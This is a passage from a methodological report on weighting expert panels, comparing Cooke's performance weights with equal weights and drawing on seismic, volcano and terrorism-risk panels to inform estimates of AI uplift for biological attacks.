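These estimates depend on assumptions about which questions are related and how strongly. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 questions on political violence were equivalent to between 8 and 15 independent questions.

The simplest correction is to divide G, which measures how far the split of an expert's true answers is from the expected split, by the ratio of the actual to the effective number of questions. Expert C in the earlier example had a split of 2, 4, 3, 1 and a calibration score of 0.31. If C answered 20 questions with a split of 4, 8, 6, 2, the score would be 0.07. If the effective number of questions were only ten, the organisers would halve G and the score would return to 0.31. Software for the Classical Model already had a setting that does this,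 but organisers had no principled way to choose its value.

In 45 past studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05 on calibration. Counting their test questions as half as many would have lowered that share to 53%. The optimised weights were more stable because they usually go to the one or two best-calibrated experts, and this correction doesn't often change who those are. Still, in 44% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight would have shifted between experts.

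The correction makes each expert's score fairer, but it may not make the panel more accurate. In Calleo's simulations, the combined estimates were about as good with the correction as without it, or slightly worse. Without the correction, every expert's score is too low, but the worst experts usually lose the most, so the best experts still get most of the weight. Organisers therefore need the correction most when they use a fixed cut-off or have to tell an expert that her estimates won't count.

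Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. When the true answer to one question falls high in an expert's range, the true answer to a similar question may tend to as well. If this correlation is at least 0.25 for every pair of questions, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones. Nobody has estimated the correlation for the Active Site questions. If it were 0.5, the 12 questions would be worth fewer than four independent ones by Calleo's formula. With the same correlation within each trial, ten questions about one trial would also be worth fewer than four, while two questions about each of five unrelated trials would be worth about eight.

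## Evidence on whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights make sense only if experts who do well on test questions also do well on target questions. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in three places:

- the test questions that set the weights
- held-out test questions, which the researchers leave out when they calculate the weights
- the target questions, if someone eventually observes the answers

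The target questions would give the best evidence, but their answers are rarely known in time. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) mentions only a few panels whose target answers later became known. Almost all published comparisons therefore use test questions.

### The questions that set the weights

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 panels, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. They compared pools by their combined score, the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 panels, and their combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological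 judgments*, reported that performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of the 78 panels across both collections.

These results overstate the benefit of performance weights, because the weights favour whoever was lucky on those same questions. Suppose ten experts are all perfectly calibrated and each answers ten test questions. Each expert's calibration score will average about 0.44, according to Cooke's simulations, and has only a 7% chance of exceeding 0.7. But if the experts' luck is independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them exceeds 0.7. The organisers would give that expert extra weight, and the pool would score well on those ten questions. On ten new questions, that expert's expected score would still be about 0.44.

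Optimising the cut-off makes this worse, because the organisers try several pools and keep the one that scores best. In a panel Colson and Cooke label "San Diego", the optimised pool had a combined score of 0.61, against 0.36 for equal weights. But on held-out questions, equal weights did better at every split size.

Even on this favourable test, the gain can be modest. Hemming and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the 58 participants, in eight groups, of their Great Barrier Reef study. The median group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and optimised performance weights. Performance weighting raised its information score from about 1.1 to about 1.6, so the benefit was a narrower range.

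### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen proposed a fairer test in his 2008 comment on Cooke's method. He removed each test question in turn, calculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time.

Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same design on 28 panels in 2008 and found a clear advantage for performance weights. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they used 40 panels, no longer found a clear advantage, and questioned whether test questions were worth the effort. Colson and Cooke distrust these results because many of the scores differ greatly from those in the original data and Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against the standard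 software.

Cooke's main objection is to the design itself, and he illustrates it with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the evidence supports them equally, so they get equal weights and the pool says 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool moves to 68% heads and gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If a head is removed instead, the missing head gets a 32% chance. Performance weights therefore predict each of the ten tosses worse than equal weights do when that toss is left out, even though the two methods give the same answer when they use all the data.

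The bias is real, but the example favors performance weights because it starts from an even split. A fair coin gives five heads in ten tosses only a quarter of the time. With six heads and four tails, the first expert would get 94% of the weight and the pool would put the chance of heads at 76%, a bad forecast for new tosses. Leaving out one question exaggerates how unstable the weights are, but they are unstable. In a panel with 23 test questions about how radioactive material disperses, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which question was left out.

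Lin and Cheng's other finding, that both kinds of pool clearly beat the single best expert on the left-out questions, is easier to accept. Colson and Cooke had found that the best expert typically scored 1.8 times as high as the equal-weight pool, but that was on the questions used to set the weights. An expert chosen for a high score on those questions has usually had some good luck, which won't carry over to others.

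### How many questions to hold out

Cooke had already used a different design in 2008, splitting the test questions in half for each of 13 panels that had at least 16, then setting weights on each half and testing them on the other. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time, but each panel supplied two of them.

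Justin Eggstaff and colleagues went further in 2014 and tried every possible split of the test questions in 62 panels, which means 1,022 splits for a panel with ten questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 45 panels, and across all 62 their score was typically more than twice as high. Their medians were also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these predictions came from the same 62 panels and mostly repeat one another.

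Every split has a cost. If only a few questions set the weights, the weights mostly reflect luck. If only a few are held out, they can't show which pool is better. In 2013, Cooke recommended holding out at least eight questions and preferably nine, so a panel with ten would set its weights from one or two. Four years later, Colson and Cooke recommended using 80% of the questions for the weights and holding out the other 20%, because the weights then resemble those that an organiser would really use. The choice affects how convincing the results from their 33 panels look:

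| Share of questions that set the weights | Panels in which performance weights won | Typical ratio of combined scores | Probability of at least as many wins by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 | 4% |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 1.53 | 0.2% |

Performance weights beat equal weights at every size. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later extended the 80% test to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels.

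But the combined score may itself favour performance weights when only two or three questions are held out. Although the performance-weighted pools in the 49 panels were more informative, their calibration scores averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty, but a large one would be hard to detect with so few questions. Suppose a pool's 90% ranges miss the truth 40% of the time. On two held-out questions, its calibration score would average 0.33, compared with 0.56 for a well-calibrated pool. If it also had twice the information score, as performance-weighted pools typically did in Colson and Cooke's data, its combined score would be higher on average. On ten held-out questions, the calibration scores would average 0.13 and 0.44, and its combined score would be much lower even with twice the information score.

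The average score of 0.43 for performance weights on two or three questions is about what one would expect if the 90% ranges missed the true value roughly a quarter of the time because they were too narrow, and had no other fault. The score for equal weights fits ranges that miss slightly more than a tenth of the time. So performance weights probably made the ranges narrower than the experts' knowledge justified. Someone who needs a usable range for a fishery may accept that, but a government that stockpiles vaccine for the upper end of the range has more reason for concern.

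### Whether performance weights improve the best estimate

Cooke and colleagues also checked how close each method's best estimate came to the truth on the questions used to set the weights. The common practice of averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 65% larger than that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 46% larger than that of the equal-weight pool's median. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from pooling the experts' whole distributions. The performance weights accounted for the rest, as the equal-weight pool's error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

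For one of their questions, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533 because a few very high guesses pulled the average up, while the medians of the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools were both close to 200. An organiser who compares a performance-weighted pool with a plain average of best guesses may therefore credit the weights with an improvement that an equal-weighted pool would also have given.

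### Whether differences between experts last

In 2015, the dispute moved to whether experts differ in stable ways that can be measured. Bolger and Rowe (2015) challenged the case for unequal weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. According to Hanea, McBride and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, opponents argue that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. An expert may score badly because she was tired or because the test questions happened to suit her colleagues. Cooke (2015) replied in the same journal that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle the matter.

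Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later tested whether differences between experts are just noise. For each test question, they shuffled the panel's answers and assigned them to imaginary experts. If a real expert's score depends only on luck, the imaginary experts should have about the same spread of scores as the real ones. They shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. They estimated that noise alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

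This is good evidence that differences between experts persist from one test question to the next. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weights, but that doesn't follow, because the differences may be too small, or too hard to detect with ten questions, for performance weights to help.

The differences may also be less general than they look. An expert who habitually guesses high will seem skilled on a set of questions whose answers all turned out high. Calleo points out that held-out tests can have this problem too. If a worldwide surge in terrorism affects many of the questions, a random split will put some of them in the set used to weight the experts and some in the set used to test the weights, so experts who were right about the surge will do well on both. He recommends keeping related questions in the same set, but the published comparisons split questions without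 regard to how they were related.

Bolger and Rowe's demand for experiments is still reasonable. Cooke acknowledges that the organisers didn't design these panels to test weighting methods, and he and his co-authors produced much of the evidence. An experiment could fix the performance weights and equal weights in advance, then score both pooled estimates on separate questions once the answers are known.

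### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Equal weights can produce a well-calibrated pool even when most of the experts in it are poorly calibrated. In the 45 published panels that Calleo analysed, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, however, the equal-weight pool scored below 0.05 only once, while the pool with optimised global weights did so twice. Overconfident experts give narrow ranges, but they usually put them in different places. The pool's range is wide enough to cover most of these places, which makes it less precise but means the truth tends to fall inside it.

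A simple average of best guesses benefits in a similar way, because one expert's errors partly cancel another's. Suppose two taxi drivers estimate the length of a trip, and their errors are independent and not systematically too high or too low. The first is typically wrong by 10 minutes. The table shows the typical error of their combined estimate:

| Second driver's typical error | Equal weights | Best possible weights | All weight on the first driver |
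|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the second driver is only slightly less accurate than the first, perfect weights barely improve on equal weights, and ignoring him makes the estimate much worse. If he is far less accurate, almost any weights that favour the first driver improve on equal weights. Performance weights therefore help much only when experts differ greatly in accuracy and the organisers can identify the better ones. If both drivers make the same mistake, such as forgetting about a closed road, no weights will correct it.

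Ten questions are often too few to identify the better experts. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time on five questions and 14% on ten. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, even 50 questions are too few to reliably tell the two apart.

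Performance weights can change completely when a few test questions are left out. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them had weights ranging from 0% to 100%. They conclude that held-out tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

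Performance weights did best in panels with at least one good expert. Across the 49 panels, the typical ratio of combined scores was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. Colson and Cooke found no clear link between the ratio and the number of experts or test questions. An organiser therefore can't guarantee a benefit by inviting more people, and won't know whether the panel includes a very good expert until the experts have answered the test questions.

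### Calleo's simulated panels

Unlike with a real panel, a researcher running a simulation can generate as many new questions as necessary. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. In one setting, half the experts were miscalibrated: their answers were systematically too high or low, too narrow, or both. In the other, six were well calibrated and two had mild faults. He measured error with a quantile score and repeated each setting 400 times.

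| Change in error on new questions, compared with equal weights | Half the experts miscalibrated | Most experts well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights with an optimised cut-off | 4% to 6% lower | between 1% higher and 5.5% lower |
| Performance weights without a cut-off | about 17% lower | 16% to 19% lower |

When he also tried calibration scores corrected for related test questions, the weights without a cut-off still reduced the error by at least 13%.

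The optimised weights gained so little because they excluded good experts. The weight was so concentrated that the effective number of experts was only about 1.2 to 1.4. Without the cut-off, it was between 2.8 and 4.4, so badly calibrated experts lost most of their influence while the good ones could still correct one another. But the Classical Model's theoretical guarantee that experts do best by being honest requires a cut-off above zero.

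Calleo's simulations gave each expert the same strengths and faults on the new questions as on the test questions, the assumption that critics doubt. The gains of 13% to 19% therefore show what weights can achieve when skill carries over, not how much a real panel would gain. The comparison between the two kinds of performance weights is more useful, since the optimised ones barely helped even under this favourable assumption.

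The real panels give some less direct support for dropping the cut-off. When Cooke and colleagues compared best estimates, either the pool with optimised item weights or the pool with global weights and no cut-off did best, depending on how heavily they counted very large errors. Colson and Cooke's held-out tests used only optimised global weights, so they don't show whether weights without a cut-off would have done better.

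### Which questions the evidence covers

The published panels mostly estimated measurable quantities, such as contamination in beef. Their test questions came from the same field and had the same form as the questions they were meant to answer. Colson and Cooke left out a volcano observatory's long-running programme and 134 overlapping food-safety panels because the same experts appeared repeatedly and the panels weren't independent.

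Some parts of an uplift estimate, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory task with AI, resemble the questions in the published panels. There is a reasonable case for using performance weights on those parts if the organisers can find enough unrelated questions. The number of people who will try to start an epidemic is less like anything those panels estimated. Attackers also respond to what defenders do, so a panel's estimate could change their behaviour, which is not a concern when a panel estimates how common bacteria are in beef.

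The yearly probability of an epidemic also differs in form from a range for a quantity, and an expert who gives good ranges may have no particular skill at telling a 0.3% chance from a 1.5% chance. Conditional estimates are even harder to score, because organisers can check at most one of the two forecasts used to estimate uplift.

Forecasting tournaments score people on the probabilities of events. In *Resources*, Cooke cites them as further support for using performance, since the winning team selected the top 2% of more than 3,000 forecasters. That team's organisers had years of data and far more people to choose from than a panel of ten specialists provides. Hanea and colleagues' questions from the same tournament usually resolved within 12 months, and a typical one was whether Turkey would release a particular prisoner by a certain date. A good record on such questions is evidence of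 skill with probabilities, but not necessarily with probabilities below 1%.

Nobody has established how far test questions can be from the target before they stop being useful. Hemming and colleagues call this an open problem, and they had trouble finding suitable questions even for the closely monitored Great Barrier Reef.

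## What earthquake and volcano panels show

Earth scientists have run panels on rare disasters for decades. US nuclear regulators came to prefer structured discussion without test questions, but since the 1990s the volcanologists who advise the Caribbean island of Montserrat have used Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions.

### Expert 5

A nuclear power plant may have to withstand stronger shaking than anyone has recorded at its site, so engineers want to know the yearly probability that shaking will exceed a given level. Analysts estimate this from how often earthquakes of each size happen nearby and how strongly they shake the ground at a given distance. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that analysts have to rely on experts' judgment for much of this information.

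Two studies in the 1980s used expert judgment to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), questioned experts individually and covered 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, put its earth scientists into teams and had its own analysts choose and weight the models of ground motion. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer.

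One ground-motion expert, known as expert 5, strongly influenced Livermore's means. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991*, a US Department of Energy document, describes doubts about how this expert adapted western data to the east and how well the resulting model fitted eastern earthquake records. It advises against using the results that expert 5 dominated. The department's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) compares estimates for the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons plant in South Carolina, with and without expert 5. It also includes Livermore's draft revised means, which were significantly lower than the originals.

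Suppose, for example, that four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. A low outlier has little effect. If the fifth expert had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been only about 20% below 1 in 100,000.

The department in effect advised giving expert 5 a weight of zero, partly because of a poor fit to data. This is close to what Cooke recommends, except that the advice came after everyone had seen the answers. If Livermore had asked all its experts to predict eastern records beforehand, it would have had a better basis for deciding whether to discount expert 5.

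### The committee's rules

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that such differences came more from how analysts ran their studies than from technical disagreements. They wanted rules that would lead independent groups to comparable results that stayed stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. This standard tests consistency, so two groups could meet it by making the same mistake.

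The committee defined four levels of study, so that a sponsor could match the effort to the difficulty and importance of a question:

| Level | Who makes the judgement | How they learn about competing views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst or small team | Published research and their own experience |
| 2 | An analyst or small team | They also contact the researchers behind the competing views |
| 3 | An analyst or small team | They also bring those researchers together to debate |
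| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a facilitator | The panel questions the researchers and debates the evidence |

For an ordinary bridge in Illinois, a level 1 analyst could read earlier hazard studies. If a geologist claimed that large earthquakes struck the area every 250 to 500 years, a level 2 analyst would ask the geologist for the evidence and ask other geologists what they thought of it. For the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest, the sponsor might pay for a level 3 debate on that question and use level 1 for the rest.

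At every level, the study aims to represent the views of the "informed technical community", meaning what specialists in general would think if they had seen the same evidence and heard the same arguments as those doing the study. At level 4, experts first give their own estimate and uncertainty, then estimate what the whole community would say. The facilitator also separates proponents, who argue for a particular theory, from evaluators, who must weigh all the theories. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground motion they would use, but they gave very similar weights to the range of models.

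Budnitz and colleagues avoided a fixed formula for several reasons. Existing formulas left out important factors. Equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, depend on each other's evidence to the same degree and fairly represent the community, and earlier studies had used equal weights without checking these conditions. Unequal weights require someone to name the best expert, which is hard to defend before a regulator. The committee therefore asked facilitators to create the conditions for equal weights through discussion, and expected this to work in most cases. If it didn't, facilitators could use unequal weights or, in rare cases, combine the views without numerical weights. The committee still preferred explicit weights where feasible, because readers can check them.

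These weights measure how typical an expert's opinion is, not how accurate the expert is. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could strike anywhere in the northwestern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, this view would get 20% of the weight. If only one specialist in a hundred would agree with it, it would get 1% under the committee's reasoning. In the example above, cutting the outlier's weight from 20% to 1% would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000, although the outlier would still account for half of the new mean.

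An expert who is right before their colleagues also has an unusual opinion, and could be mistaken for an outlier. The committee partly guarded against this by counting experts as outliers only if they also couldn't support their view with solid data or reasoning. But the facilitator and the rest of the panel, who hold the majority view, decide whether the support is solid.

Regulators have since revised the rules. Guidelines from 2012 replaced the "informed technical community" with the range of "technically defensible interpretations", so an interpretation no longer has to be popular to count. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, a further update by Ake, Munson and colleagues, keeps the structured process. A level 3 study from 2008 to 2011 produced a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. The model replaced those that industry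 and government had used since the late 1980s, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. EPRI warned that the new model might give higher probabilities for the same shaking, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Seismic models allow U.S. nuclear facilities to reassess seismic risk* (2012). Neither the original rules nor the revisions require organisers to score experts on questions with known answers.

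### A volcano under Yucca Mountain

A panel on volcanic risk in Nevada used equal weights to estimate a probability too small to check. The Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain, and in the mid-1990s it asked ten experts how likely rising magma was to cut through the repository. Kevin Coppersmith, a member of SSHAC, helped run the panel. The combined estimate had a mean of about 1.5 in 100 million per year and a 90% range from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million.

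At the mean rate, magma would reach the repository about once in 67 million years, so nobody will learn from the outcome which expert was right. Even so, regulators let the department ignore events with a yearly probability below 1 in 100 million. The panel's mean was only just above that threshold, so modestly different weights might have moved it below.

Organisers could have tested the experts, though, by asking them to predict drilling results. Years after the first panel, geologists drilled into magnetic anomalies near the site to find out whether they were buried volcanoes and how old they were. Predicting those results differs from forecasting the next eruption, but both draw on knowledge of where and when magma has risen in the area. A 2008 update with eight experts put the yearly probability at about 3 in 100 million, twice the original figure.

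### Scoring the scientists on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 and later destroyed the island's main town. In June 1997 it killed 19 people, and that December a panel of scientists produced the first comprehensive risk assessment. The panel and its successor committee then updated the assessment, usually every six months (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015, *Risk assessment case history*).

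The scientists wanted to avoid a repeat of 1976, when the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe evacuated many people for an eruption that never developed and scientists became caught up in a public controversy. *Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall, 2005) explains that this experience led Aspinall, a volcanologist, and his team to adopt a formal procedure. The team had scored 75 people with the Classical Model by then.

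They limited the range of the weights by keeping the software's "calibration power" setting low, which makes it treat the test as if it had fewer questions. Halving the effective number of questions for the three experts in the earlier worked example would change their weights from 64%, 36% and 0.02% to 49%, 49% and 2%. Aspinall wanted to stop the weights from varying too much when lives depended on the decision. Montserrat is therefore evidence for moderate performance weighting, not for the optimised form that often gives one or two experts all the weight.

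The panel used measurements and physical models where it could, and experts' estimates where it couldn't. Its assessment of January 1998, which the Montserrat Volcano Observatory published, included these scenarios for the next six months:

| Scenario | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million cubic metres of the lava dome collapse and hot flows run down the Belham valley | 1 in 10 | 5 |
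| 30 million cubic metres collapse and take the same route | 1 in 125 | 15 |
| An explosion 10 times as powerful as that of September 1996 sends hot surges outwards | 1 in 500 | 100 |
| An explosion 30 times as powerful does the same | 1 in 2,000 | 190 |

The scientists also estimated how much different evacuation policies would help. With people living where they were, the chance of at least one death within six months was 9–13%. If the authorities strictly enforced the exclusion zone, which meant moving only 134 people, it fell to 0.35–0.5%. Both estimates assume the same volcano, so the difference between them is the effect of the policy. Many conditional forecasts about AI don't isolate an effect in this way, because experts also infer something about the rest of the world from the condition.

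### How the forecasts turned out

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the panel's forecasts with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast's squared error with that of a simple baseline:

> skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast ÷ squared error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than the baseline scores below zero. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reports a panel's forecast of a 34.1% chance that the next significant development within a year would be lava flowing out again. Against a baseline of 50%, this forecast would score 0.53 if the event didn't happen and −0.74 if it did.

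The panel beat the baseline on 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%), including 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life (81%, though Aspinall gives 83%). Aspinall notes that the 14 failures among these include some important life-threatening scenarios, and takes this as a sign that the panel was cautious. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or been larger than they had allowed for.

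The panel's record is good, but the test was easy. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline only as "uninformed". If it was 50%, the panel could beat it on every rare event that didn't happen just by calling the event unlikely. Counting successes also gives a forecast of 40% the same credit as one of 1%. Aspinall and Wadge, who published the results, had both worked on the forecasts.

The main problem with using these forecasts to choose weights is that nobody compared them with an equal-weight pool of the same answers. Aspinall says the procedure leaves an auditable trail, so the comparison may still be possible. Researchers could calculate what equal weights would have predicted each time, and check whether the scientists who did best on the test questions also made the best forecasts about the volcano. This wouldn't be the kind of experiment that Bolger and Rowe called for, but it would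 use real target questions with known answers, which hardly any other panel has.

The fall in deaths is even weaker evidence. The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the publication of Aspinall and Wadge's account. Aspinall and Wadge say hot flows in later years travelled far enough to have caused casualties if officials hadn't restricted access. But they say few, if any, decisions to move the zone boundaries can be traced directly to the committee's advice, because the observatory gave the day-to-day guidance.

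### Aspinall's case for scoring

In 2005, Aspinall argued for the Classical Model to earthquake engineers from the nuclear industry. He started from the premise that experts are not all equal, and said the model offers a formal way to deal with "Expert 5". Each expert's contribution is traceable, and because a calculation sets the weights, the advice doesn't depend on who argues most forcefully. He said a typical expert's response was that the pooled answer wasn't exactly their own number, but they couldn't object to it.

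His 2013 talk includes an example of an outlier. Six experts estimated the number of deaths behind a health claim that Kuwait made after the first Gulf War. Their best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874, which have a plain average of 541. Pooling their full distributions with equal weights gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, and performance weights gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. As with the beef samples in Cooke's data, most of the improvement over a plain average came from pooling distributions, and the weights mainly narrowed the range. Nobody knows the true number, so we can't tell whether the narrower range is better. The United Nations commission that judged the claim rejected the evidence because it was "not actual data".

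Aspinall is right about expert 5, because eastern earthquake records existed and experts could have tried to predict them. He concedes that individual scores are harder to justify in his own field than in some other disciplines. He also points out that many scientists are unfamiliar with subjective probability and that the method needs a specialist to run it.

### What no weights could have fixed

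On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami killed about 18,000 people and led to the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The experts behind the government's hazard maps had divided the offshore fault into segments and assumed the segments would not all break together. The largest earthquake they allowed for on that fault had a magnitude of about 8.2 and would have released about a sixteenth as much energy.

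A weighted average can't be higher than the highest estimate in it. If every expert on a panel gives a magnitude 9 earthquake zero probability, the pooled probability will also be zero, whatever the weights. Test questions would probably not expose the mistake, because an expert could be wrong about the largest possible earthquake and still predict ordinary ones very well.

Some scientists had evidence against the assumption. Geologists had found sand that a great tsunami carried far inland in 869, and the geophysicist Robert McCaffrey had argued in 2008 that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake on any fault of this type. Organisers could have invited them to a panel, and SSHAC's rule that evaluators must hear competing theories would have helped get their evidence heard. But a facilitator who weighted opinions by how common they were would have given theirs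 very little weight.

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, concluded that the maps were misleading. He pointed out that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck where the maps showed relatively low risk. Hazard modellers such as Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied that a few earthquakes can't refute a map of probabilities, and that a wrong maximum magnitude is a fault in the input, not in the method. The first point is fair. If a map gives each of 1,000 towns a 10% chance of strong shaking in 50 years, about 100 of them should experience it, and a critic who looks only at those towns will always find "failures". The second point is true but does little to help someone who has to rely on the map, since the experts supplied the input.

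A better test compares a whole map with many years of shaking. Edward Brooks, Seth Stein and Bruce Spencer did this in 2016, using 510 years of Japanese records. One measure compared the share of places where shaking was stronger than predicted with the share expected from the maps. On this measure, Japan's hazard maps did worse than a map that gave the whole country the same hazard, and worse than maps with the hazard levels shuffled at random. But Japan's maps did better when the researchers measured how far the predicted shaking was from the strongest shaking observed at each place. The maps were better at showing which places were more dangerous than at predicting how often shaking would exceed the predicted level.

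The records also need interpretation. In 2024, Stein and other seismologists examined why hazard models in several countries seemed to predict stronger shaking than people had historically reported. They traced much of the gap to the equations that convert ground motion into the intensity scale used for old damage reports, so the models may be more accurate than they had seemed.

### What carries over to AI uplift

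The problem of Expert 5's influence also arises in surveys about AI risk. Estimates in the survey by Parry and colleagues varied so widely that the highest would dominate a mean. Reporting the median hides this problem without solving it, because calculating expected deaths requires a mean. Organisers should at least report how much the mean changes when they leave out each expert in turn, as the Department of Energy did for one expert.

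SSHAC's separation of roles is also useful, because a researcher who built a test of AI's virology skills could explain what it measures without also helping to decide how much it matters. Representing the informed community is harder, because virologists, AI researchers and terrorism specialists each understand part of the problem, and an opinion that is common in one group may be rare in another. A facilitator would have to decide what share of the community each group makes up before deciding who is an outlier.

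The Japanese case suggests looking for assumptions that the whole panel shares. A panel on AI might take for granted, for example, that attackers work alone or that making a virus requires hands-on laboratory work. An organiser can ask each expert what would have to be true for the risk to be ten times higher, then invite someone who believes that it is true.

The scoring on Montserrat is harder to copy. The panel had 110 outcomes from the same volcano and further evidence from others. To estimate the chance of an explosion far larger than any known on the island, the scientists could start from a worldwide rate of about one eruption of that size every 25 years among some 1,500 volcanoes. They could then adjust that rate, roughly 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year, for the type of magma. There is no comparable rate for epidemics started with the help of AI, and the AI models change between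 meetings.

Unlike an attacker, a volcano also doesn't react to precautions. Moving a village north on Montserrat doesn't change where the hot flows go. But if a government makes DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for a supplier abroad or choose another weapon. A panel that estimates the effect of a safeguard therefore has to estimate how attackers will react to it, and a good record of predicting natural hazards is weak evidence of an expert's ability to do that.

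## What bioweapons and terrorism panels show

Panels on terrorism have to judge what people will choose to do, so their work is closer to estimating AI uplift than the work of volcano panels is. Some of these panels made forecasts for periods that have since ended, and two answered enough test questions for researchers to score them with the Classical Model.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. Eighty-five answered, among them the former defence secretaries Frank Carlucci and William Cohen. Lugar asked for the probability of a nuclear explosion in an attack "somewhere in the world", of a "major" biological or chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", and of a dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material)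 affecting a major portion of a city. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these answers:

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

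Most of the averages are well above the medians because some experts gave very high answers. For a nuclear attack within ten years, one expert said 0% and four said 100%. For a biological attack, three said less than 4% and four said 97% or more.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the attacks happened. For chemical attacks, that depends on the word "terrorist" in the question. Without it, the sarin attack that killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 would have counted. The United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian army, so most definitions of terrorism would exclude the attack.

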